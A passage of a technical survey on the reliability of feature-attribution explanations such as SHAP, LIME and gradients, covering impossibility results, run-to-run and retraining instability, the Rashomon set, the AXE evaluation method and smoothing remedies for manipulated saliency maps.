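The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere to produce the desired score. In the quadratic example, adding a triangular bump of height $h$ between −1.5 and 0.5 changes nothing around $x = 1$, so the prediction and slope there stay the same. But the bump raises the average output over the baseline by $h/3$, which lowers the score by the same amount. A bump of height 7.5 gives a score of −3, a dip of the same depth gives +2, and other heights or depths can give any other score.

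A model whose output rises near the input can have the same scores as one whose output falls there, because the second model's output can be changed far from the input until the scores match. The user's rule must then treat the two models alike. If it returns "rises" with probability $p$, its sensitivity is at most $p$ because of the first model, and its specificity is at most $1 - p$ because of the second. With several features, the same adjustment can be made separately to each part of an additive model.

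A model class is rich enough if it includes functions with such bends. Neural networks qualify, since three ReLU units can produce the triangular bump. In a linear model, which cannot bend, a feature with weight $w_j$ gets the score $w_j (x_j - \mathbb{E}[X'_j])$, so a user who knows the baseline can divide the score by $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X'_j]$ and recover the slope exactly. The argument also needs a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or a full training set normally does.

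### Whether trained networks behave this badly

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten retrained networks for each, to measure how often scores mislead about the models people train. A worst case over all possible models does not show this, since it can involve triangular bumps that nobody would add to a network on purpose. They tested two practical uses of attributions. In recourse, a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. In finding spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore.

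SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour around the input could do better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These results suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions. But they come from two tasks and a limited set of networks, so they do not give an error rate for any particular model in use. The image results mean that a radiologist with an unreliable SHAP map cannot fix the problem just by switching to a simpler explainer.

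*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) starts from earlier findings that even exactly computed SHAP scores can mislead about which features have more influence, and proposes a modified definition of the scores.

### Slope and curvature

The gradient is designed for questions about changing a feature near the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it answers them correctly if the change is small enough. At $x = 1$, the quadratic has a slope of 3. Raising $x$ from there raises the output, and lowering $x$ by less than 1.5 lowers the output. Considering smaller changes does not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because their score is −0.5 however small the change is.

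The two kinds of score do coincide for models that are nearly straight. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. For a smooth model and a single baseline point $x'$, they show that the scores must equal

$$a = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. If the scores also respond in a bounded way to changes in the model, the remainder $r$ is no larger than $L d M / 2$. Here $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ is the bound on how strongly the scores respond.

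Averaged over the baseline, the first term for the quadratic is $3 \times (1 - 0) = 3$ and the remainder is −3.5. The score is again −0.5, because the curvature outweighs the slope and reverses the sign. For the straight line the remainder is zero. A user could in principle use the bound to check when a score is safe to read as a slope, but its factor $d$ is over 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the bound is unlikely to guarantee much for such images. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions. One of the resulting scores is the model's average output with the feature held at its current value, which does not contain the slope either.

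Curvature can also make the gradient misleading. Adding a ripple to the falling line from the table gives the model $1.5 - x/2 + 0.001 \sin(10000(x - 1))$. No output changes by more than 0.001, but the slope at $x = 1$ jumps from −0.5 to 9.5. The new gradient correctly predicts that the output will rise for steps below about 0.0003, but it predicts the wrong direction for a step of 0.1. A user who sees only the gradient cannot tell which steps are small enough for its prediction to hold, and the gradient may also change sharply when the input changes slightly.

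### What the user has to know about the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues develop this difficulty into a general theory for tabular data. They begin with the class of functions that a user considers possible, given what she knows about the model. The prediction at $x_0$ rules out all functions with a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is uninformative if, for almost any finite random sample of other points, every combination of outputs that was possible given the prediction alone remains possible once she has the explanation.

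By this standard, most common explanations give the user no information about complicated models. The results also cover anchors and counterfactuals, which are not feature attributions. An anchor is a rule such as "age over 50 and blood pressure under 120", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same label. A counterfactual is another input with a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
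|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a bounded gradient that cannot change faster than a fixed rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for only some matching inputs | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual not known to be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |

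The SHAP result is perhaps the most surprising, since SHAP uses the model's outputs across a large part of the input space. But the scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never share one. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore use tiny leaves to give those points any outputs, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the SHAP scores the same. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it can make only a limited number of such adjustments.

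The result holds even for additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If the function can jump anywhere, a doctor who knows that a blood pressure of 140 contributes 0.3 still cannot infer what 139 would contribute.

Anchors and counterfactuals become informative for complicated models when they guarantee something about a whole region. If an anchor's rule holds for every matching input, the model gives the same label throughout a box. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest one, all points closer to $x_0$ have the same label as $x_0$. Günther and colleagues note that in practice programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which does not guarantee that they are the nearest.

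Günther and colleagues prove that individually uninformative gradient and SHAP explanations remain uninformative in any finite number, because a function from a rich class can be made to satisfy each explanation by changing it on an arbitrarily small part of the input space. Practitioners often average absolute SHAP scores over many inputs and discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) investigates whether this practice is sound.

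This standard is demanding because the user may exclude a function only if it is strictly incompatible with what she has seen. Someone with good reason to think that wildly jagged models are rare can still learn from an explanation that is uninformative by this standard. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, and they do not consider explanations useless for exploring data or debugging code. They object to high-risk uses, where people need to rely on the conclusions, and recommend that explanations for those uses come with facts about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

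### Local versions of SHAP

Another response, *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025), keeps the Shapley rule but replaces SHAP's distant reference inputs with random perturbations centred on the input being explained. It also divides the variance of the model's output among the features, rather than the average output, so a feature scores highly if fixing its value makes the output vary much less.

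For the two models in the table, with perturbations of standard deviation 0.1, the quadratic gets a score of about −0.091 and the line gets −0.0025. All the variance reductions in this example are negative by the method's convention, and their sizes show that the quadratic is far more sensitive near the input. These scores are more informative than two identical scores of −0.5, but squaring removes the direction of the effect. A line with slope −3 would get −0.09, almost the same as the rising quadratic, so a person seeking recourse would learn which feature matters but not which way to change it. Gajewski and colleagues report that their method outperforms Kernel SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

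Closer baselines also do not solve the problem of collinear features, where one feature can be calculated from others by a linear formula. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when some features are collinear, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, "complete" describes a ranking, not a sum of scores.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely, then run the model on inputs that answer it. A single extra run at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes the two models in the table above, which SHAP could not do. Computing SHAP scores already takes many runs of the model, so querying it directly needs no additional access.

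A precise question specifies which features change, by how much, and how large an effect counts. For one feature, the user can test a series of values across the range. If she knows that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit, and she spaces the tests $s$ apart, then every output between two tests is within $Ls/2$ of the output at the nearest test. Without such a limit, she could miss a large effect between two tests.

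Changing several features together requires more queries. Five values for each of ten features make 9.8 million combinations. Random sampling requires fewer queries if the user can tolerate missing rare cases. If 5 percent of the allowed changes produce the effect, 59 random queries will find at least one with 95 percent probability. Rarer effects require more queries.

A query can still mislead if the altered input is unrealistic, as deletion tests can when they replace pixels with grey. It also measures only the model's response. A loan applicant who changes jobs to raise her income may also change her length of employment, and a query that alters only income leaves out the second change.

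Another limitation of direct querying is that the user must first have a question. A saliency map can suggest one, as it did for DeGrave and colleagues, but the evidence that their networks relied on the laterality markers came from queries.

When there are too many parts to test one by one, a program can learn an attribution for the stated question. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for the internal components of language models. The user chooses a loss function that measures how far the model's behaviour departs from what she wants to preserve, and the program learns an order in which to keep components so that this loss stays low. Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply, because only the order of the scores matters and the scores need not add up to anything. They also describe it as the kind of method Bilodeau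 and colleagues called for, since it optimises the task directly. The order depends on the chosen loss, so a user with a different question has to run the training again.

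## How explanations vary between runs and between equally accurate models

Attribution scores can change if the explainer runs again or the developer retrains the model from a different random start, even when the prediction and accuracy stay the same. A user who receives one attribution doesn't see the other scores she might have received. The scores can vary this way even when no one is trying to manipulate the explanation.

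### Repeated runs on the same model

LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so their explanations can vary between runs. When LIME keeps only a few features, it can pick them one at a time, so a chance change in an early pick can change the later ones. Kernel SHAP's results depend on which subsets of features it samples and on the background rows, usually a limited selection from the training data, that it uses to fill in absent features.

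The effect is easiest to calculate for Shapley sampling, a simple version of SHAP. It scores feature $j$ by averaging what the feature adds to $n$ randomly drawn subsets:

$$\hat{a}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[v(S_i \cup \{j\}) - v(S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}_j) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the feature's contribution from subset to subset. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many samples. If two features have a true gap of $\Delta$ between their scores, a run ranks them in the wrong order with probability

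$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose income has a true score of 0.050 and debt has 0.045, and both have $\sigma = 0.1$. With 100 samples per feature, each score is typically off by about 0.01, which is twice the gap. Debt comes out ahead in 36 percent of runs, and two runs disagree about the order 46 percent of the time. With 1,600 samples, the wrong order still appears in 8 percent of runs. A feature with a true score of 0.2 would stay in first place almost every time.

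Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times per input on real data, using 100 background rows and keeping the trained model fixed. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature varied across the five runs for 68 percent of the test inputs. The figure was 8 percent on German Credit and 11 percent on a diabetes dataset.

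One German Credit applicant shows how bad a single case can be. The model gave a 94 percent probability of bad credit risk, and two runs had no feature in common among their top three:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
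| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

For this applicant, no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This is far from typical, as the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs. But the instability was not apparent from the 94 percent probability, and Hwang and colleagues also found that confident predictions elsewhere often had unstable rankings.

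The choice of metric can hide how much explanations vary between runs. The straight-line distance between two runs' lists of scores almost never exceeded a randomised reference value, yet the set of top three features changed in 49 percent of pairs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Small errors can reorder scores that are small and close together.

Using more background rows helps. Increasing them from 100 to 1,600 lowered the 49 percent to 19 percent. Replacing the rows with a few cluster centres makes repeated runs nearly identical, but it changes the baseline, so SHAP estimates a different quantity. For a decision tree on the same dataset, the top three features computed with cluster centres differed from those computed with the full training data in 89 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for ordinary random rows.

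LIME seems to be noisier than SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Feature rankings from two LIME runs on unchanged data differed more than rankings from before and after a numerical feature was divided into bins. However, the runs before and after binning used the same random seed, which probably cancelled some of the noise.

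LIME's scores depend on the width of the neighbourhood it samples, and changing that width can even reverse a score's sign. Take $f(x) = x^3 - x$ at $x = 0$, with normally distributed samples of standard deviation $s$ around that point. The best-fitting line has slope $3s^2 - 1$. For $s = 0.1$ the score is −0.97, close to the gradient of −1, and for $s = 1$ it is +2. Both scores are exact for their neighbourhood widths, so taking more samples would not remove the difference.

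### Bounding the sampling error

The variance formula gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for each score, $\hat{a}_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$. In the example with 100 samples, the scores for income and debt are each uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction, so a user who saw these intervals would know not to trust the order of the two scores.

Intervals for individual scores do not guarantee that the whole ranking is correct. Luck partly determines which estimate is highest, and 20 features make 190 pairs that could be in the wrong order. Standard corrections for so many comparisons are so strict that often no pair's order can be confirmed.

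*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a test that largely avoids this problem by accounting for the top feature having been chosen for its high score. The test compares that feature with every other one and confirms its rank only if the largest p-value is at most $\alpha$, the accepted error rate. The procedure then repeats for second place and so on until a comparison fails. The confirmed part of the ranking is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ if the estimates are independent, unbiased and roughly normal, with known variances.

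On German Credit with $\alpha = 0.05$, this procedure could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. The remedy is to draw more samples. For two features that the test could not separate, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the number of samples each one needs as

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat{a}_1 - \hat{a}_2}\right)^2 (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$$

where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for $\alpha = 0.05$. For income and debt, with an estimated gap of 0.005, this gives about 3,070 samples per feature. If the true gap is also 0.005, a new sample of that size passes the test only about half the time, so it makes sense to draw somewhat more. Half the gap requires four times the samples, and no number is enough for an exact tie.

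A program cannot simply keep sampling and stop the first time an ordinary test succeeds, because each look at the data is another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two stopping rules:

- SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which remains valid however often the program checks it. It stops when the evidence for the ranking, measured by a likelihood ratio, exceeds a threshold.
- StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features it could not separate and draws new ones, using the formula above. It spends little effort on features that are clearly ahead or clearly unimportant.

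Tests of StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP used 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with 50 runs per input. StableSHAP's error rate on the worst input reached 10 percent at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 percent at $\alpha = 0.2$, exactly the permitted limits. Drawing new samples makes each test valid by itself, but the chance of error still grows with repeated attempts, so these measured rates matter more than the formal argument. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often ran out of samples. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every dataset had some inputs for which it could not settle the order of the top five features. An adapted version of LIME also stayed within the limits, though it failed to settle the top five on two datasets.

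These guarantees mean that another run would probably give the same ranking, and that the ranking matches the one an unlimited number of samples would give. They do not ensure that the ranking is faithful. For example, the score of −0.5 for the quadratic model in the previous section was misleading even though it contained no sampling error. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model with SHAP and a linear surrogate, and reports separately how stable the surrogate's coefficients are and how well the surrogate reproduces the model's output. A surrogate can have very stable coefficients and still fit badly.

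### Equally accurate models

Even an explainer without sampling error can give a different answer after retraining, because training does not produce a unique model. For an error measure $L$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the equally accurate models are those with

$$L(f) \le L_{\min} + \epsilon$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest error of any model considered. The literature calls this group the Rashomon set.

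Suppose a dataset records the same blood test in two columns, so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every patient. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make identical predictions on all the data. With a zero baseline, SHAP attributes the whole prediction to the first column for one model and to the second column for the other. Each explanation is faithful to its model, so the explanation could switch when a hospital retrains its model, without any change in accuracy.

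Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied how much ordinary randomness in training contributes to differences between explanations. For three tabular and two image datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks. In three of the groups, the networks differed in only one respect: their initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A fourth group varied all three. They then used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion to identify the most important features, and compared these between networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

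On the tabular data, the initial weights had the largest effect, and networks that started from different weights shared the fewest top features. Varying all three sources of randomness at once gave similar results. On images, the three sources differed less in their effect. This may be due to the type of data or the type of network, since Apicella and colleagues used convolutional networks only for the images.

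The number of equally accurate models did not reliably indicate how much their explanations differed. Changing the data order often produced more models close to the best accuracy than changing the initial weights did, but the important features differed less among those models. A developer who finds that most retrained networks reach the same accuracy therefore cannot conclude that they use the same features.

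Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while rerunning SHAP changed it more on their two datasets with about 45,000 rows. A developer can make the same comparison before deciding whether to use computing time for more SHAP samples or for a more stable model. Neither study deliberately searched for models with unusual explanations. Such a search, like the one that moved the lung maps into and out of the radiologists' masks, can find much larger differences.

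### Unreliable explainers or different models

When two equally accurate models get different explanations, the models may work differently, as with the duplicate blood test, or the explainer may have introduced the difference. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tried to find out which is more common. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering and is useful when nobody knows a program's correct output but people know how its outputs should relate to each other.

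They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets, one of house prices in California and one of wine quality. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted features by a fixed amount and checked five relations between the explanations and the models' responses:

| Expected relation | Housing violations, SHAP / LIME | Wine violations, SHAP / LIME |
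|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% / 6% | 26% / 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% / 2% | 14% / 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% / 72% | 66% / too few cases |
| Features with scores near zero have almost no effect | 33% / 30% | 28% / 26% |
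| The effects of the top two features have about the same ratio as their scores | 51% / 33% | 70% / 69% |

The third relation, which is the most relevant to the question, requires two comparisons to hold, so it would fail 75 percent of the time if each had an independent 50 percent chance of holding. It failed 76 percent of the time for SHAP on the housing data. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explainer, not the models.

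That conclusion fits the data but is slightly stronger than the test supports. A correct SHAP score can violate these relations because it does not measure the effect of a small shift. Also, when two features are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference between models or samples can swap their order without any meaningful difference in sensitivity.

Disagreements about the top feature were also rare. They affected 10 to 12 percent of comparisons between models for SHAP, 3 percent for LIME on housing, and almost none for LIME on wine. LIME's agreement could mean that one feature dominates in every model, or that its simple linear fit hides differences between the models, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations. The agreement is consistent with the evidence that LIME is noisy, since a feature with a large lead still ranks first even when all the scores vary.

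Another way to separate the two causes is to apply several explainers to one model. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, did this with LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the output and a reference output back through a network. They altered each input slightly, kept only changes that left the predicted class the same, and measured the average rank correlation between the old and new explanations. A score of 100 means identical rankings:

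| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 17.8 | 13.5 | 85.0 |
| Bank marketing | 33.1 | 10.3 | 78.7 |
| Home equity loans | 22.8 | 9.3 | 84.2 |
| Breast cancer | 56.1 | 17.3 | 98.4 |
| White wine | 54.0 | 36.1 | 93.0 |

All three methods explained the same neural network for each dataset, so the large gaps in their scores must come from the explainers. The scores measure stability across similar inputs, not across models, and some of LIME's and SHAP's instability may be sampling error that would appear even if the input stayed the same. DeepLIFT's high scores do not show that it is faithful. The scores still suggest that a user who compares two models with a single run of LIME or SHAP may mostly be comparing noise.

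### AXE

AXE is an evaluation method that tries to identify the better of several conflicting explanations without knowing the correct one. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, start from the idea that a good explanation should help people predict what the model will do. If the features it ranks highest are the right ones, then inputs with similar values for those features should get the same prediction. For each input, AXE works as follows:

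1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation.
2. Find the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Compare this with the model's actual output.

The final score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is correct. Suppose the data form four clusters around $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$, and the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. For an input at $(2, 2)$, an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first leads to neighbours that all have output 1, so it scores about 1. An explanation that ranks $x_2$ first leads to neighbours from both sides of the boundary $x_1 = 0$, so it scores about 0.5. A test that slightly changes the top feature and checks whether the output changes would score both explanations zero, because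 a small step from $(2, 2)$ does not cross the boundary.

Using four features and five neighbours, AXE scored four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction: SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. These scores cover a single patient, so they are weak evidence about the explainers in general.

A stronger test used models built to mislead explanation methods. These models based their decisions on race or gender for real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations attributed the decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues found that AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten cases. Two metrics that measure how the output responds to changed features failed half of their checks, probably because they also rely on artificial inputs.

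Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to equally accurate models in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They argue that explanations should differ when two models reach their predictions on real data in different ways, and be the same when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. In the deceptive cases, AXE meets the second requirement because it never queries the model on artificial inputs.

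AXE cannot fully meet the first, because it uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanation. Two models with the same predictions on the dataset therefore always get the same score for the same explanation. For the duplicate blood test, AXE rates both columns equally, whichever one the model uses. More generally, an explanation can score well by naming a feature the model ignores, if that feature is closely related to one the model uses.

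AXE can therefore show that an explanation does not help predict the model's output, which is evidence that the explainer is at fault. When two different explanations both score well, AXE cannot show whether the models work differently. Querying the models directly, by changing $x_1$ while keeping $x_2$ fixed, could show this. No patient in the data has that combination of values, but the answer would matter if another hospital recorded only one of the two columns.

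### Averaging explanations

Averaging several runs on the same model reduces sampling error, just as drawing more samples in one run does. Averaging over different models is harder to justify. For the two blood-test models, the average gives each column half the credit, which is wrong for both.

Vascotto and colleagues averaged explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. They computed each explanation with a method suited to that type of model and scaled the three to the same length before averaging. On all five datasets, the average's score for stability across similar inputs was above the lowest of the three separate scores but below their mean. On the income data, for example, the separate explanations scored 61, 89 and 85, and their average scored 75. The comparison is slightly uneven because the average was tested only on altered inputs for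 which all three models kept their predictions, but it provides no evidence that averaging makes explanations more stable.

Averaging can also hide important features. If two models give a feature a score of 0.1 and a third gives it −0.2, the average is zero, although the feature matters in all three. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a better way to combine the scores.

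Averaged explanations make more sense when the models' predictions are also averaged. If the final prediction is the average of several models' outputs, then the average of their exact SHAP scores, computed with the same baseline, is the exact SHAP explanation of that prediction. This is because Shapley values are weighted sums of model outputs. The result does not hold if the models decide by majority vote.

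Even then, the average does not show how much the models disagree. Apicella and colleagues recommend also reporting the standard deviation of each score across models, or how often each feature is among the most important. They advise presenting a case as uncertain, instead of giving a single prediction or explanation, when accurate models strongly disagree on it.

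## How small input changes alter an explanation

An explanation can also change when the model, explainer and random seed stay fixed but the input changes slightly. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested six explainers, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, on 100 ImageNet photographs each. They altered each photograph so little that a viewer would hardly notice, but its explanation map then closely resembled that of an unrelated picture. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog resembled the map for a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about a thousandth.

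Those alterations were deliberate, but ordinary image noise has a similar, milder effect. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten explainers and eight networks on skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Lowering the contrast of the skin images reduced the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, only from 0.91 to 0.90, but the SmoothGrad maps before and after had a structural similarity (SSIM) of just 0.62, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.95, perhaps partly because its maps are coarse. JPEG compression changed the maps too, but it also cut accuracy to 0.77, so some of those explanations changed along with the prediction.

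### Why gradients jump

A function can have the same value at two nearby points but very different gradients. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and at $(0.99, 1.00)$ it is $(0, 1)$. The output is 1.00 at both points and each feature differs by only 0.01, but a gradient explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$ at the first point and to $x_2$ at the second.

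In larger ReLU networks, the gradient jumps in many more places. Each ReLU adds a kink where its input crosses zero. Sarpong and Commey describe the resulting prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, because the gradient stays the same within each linear piece and jumps at the border to the next.

### Bounding the change

For a network without kinks, there is a limit to how fast the gradient can change. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive it as follows for a class score $f$:

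1. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the score of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes.
2. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path from $x$ to $x'$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes along the path gives the total change in the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(\gamma(t)) \, \dot\gamma(t) \, dt$$

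3. Let $H^*$ be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. No step along the path can change the gradient by more than $H^*$ times the length of the step, so

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le H^* \cdot \mathrm{length}(\gamma)$$

The shortest path is the straight line, so the length can be the ordinary distance between the two inputs.

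A single neuron shows how the bound depends on the activation function. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. A neuron with weight 2 computes $f(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(2x)$, and differentiating twice brings out the weight twice, so the second derivative of $f$ is at most $4 \times \beta/4 = \beta$. Over a path of length 0.05, the gradient can therefore move by at most $0.05\beta$:

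| Activation | Bound on the gradient's change | Actual change from $x = -0.025$ to $0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| ReLU | None from this formula | 2 |

The ReLU gradient jumps from 0 to 2 whenever the path crosses zero, however short the path is. The second derivative of ReLU is 0 everywhere else, so a program that computed the Hessian only at the data points would wrongly report perfect stability. Dombrowski and colleagues extend their 2020 bound to ReLU networks. The new limit depends only on the weights, so smaller weights mean smaller jumps, but a jump does not shrink as the two inputs move closer together.

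### Curvature

The 2019 analysis derives a similar bound from geometry. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An image that changes while the output stays the same moves along this surface, and the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends.

If the contour is a circle of radius 0.1, moving 0.05 along it turns the gradient by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. On a circle of radius 10 the same move turns it by 0.3 degrees. Curvature is one divided by the radius. For a softplus network whose gradient never gets too close to zero in the region, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

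$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(x, x') \le \beta \, C \, d(x, x')$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $x$, and $C$ depends on the weights. The distance $d$ is measured along the surface, so two images that look almost identical can be far apart if the surface folds back on itself. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite.

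### How loose the bound is in deep networks

For the single neuron, the bound is almost exact. For deep networks, calculating $H^*$ from the weights can give a number too large to use. Suppose a fully connected softplus network has $L$ layers and the weights of every layer have norm $w$. The 2020 theorem then gives

$$H^* \le \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{L} w^{L+m}$$

For one layer with $w = 2$, the bound is $\beta$, as before. For ten such layers with $\beta = 1$, it is about 524,000, which would allow the gradient to change by about 26,000 over a path of length 0.05. But the gradient of this network cannot be longer than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so no two gradients can differ by more than 2,048, and the bound adds no information. A norm of 2 is also small, since a layer of 100 by 100 weights of typical size 0.1 has norm 10.

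The formula is so loose because it assumes that every layer amplifies its input as much as possible and that every neuron is at its most curved point. Calculating the Hessian directly avoids this, but it takes one backward pass per pixel and covers only one input, not its neighbourhood. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes explanations unstable: large weights, sharp activations and high curvature. A usable guarantee needs another approach, such as the certified maps in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

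### Smoothing only the explanation

The easiest remedy does not require changing the trained model. In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the original network for predictions but replaced ReLU with the smoother softplus function, with $\beta$ around 1, when computing explanations. As they lowered $\beta$, the explanation maps of manipulated images returned to their original form. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but such attacks were considerably less effective.

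SmoothGrad has much the same effect as softplus smoothing. For a network with one layer, averaging the gradient over noise from a particular distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the results are only similar. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

SmoothGrad was also the most stable explainer for convolutional networks when Repetto and colleagues deliberately altered medical images by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. For ResNet50 on chest X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps from before and after the change had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient. A measure that blurs both maps before comparing them gave the two explainers nearly equal scores, 0.75 and 0.76. The importance that the plain gradient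 assigned to pixels had apparently moved mostly to neighbouring pixels, which matters less to a doctor who only wants to know which part of the lung to look at.

Softplus smoothing shares a drawback with SmoothGrad, because both explain an altered copy of the model. At $x = -0.025$, a ReLU neuron with weight 2 outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0. The softplus version with $\beta = 1$ has a gradient of 0.98 there, so the smoothed explanation gives the feature a substantial score even though the original neuron is inactive.

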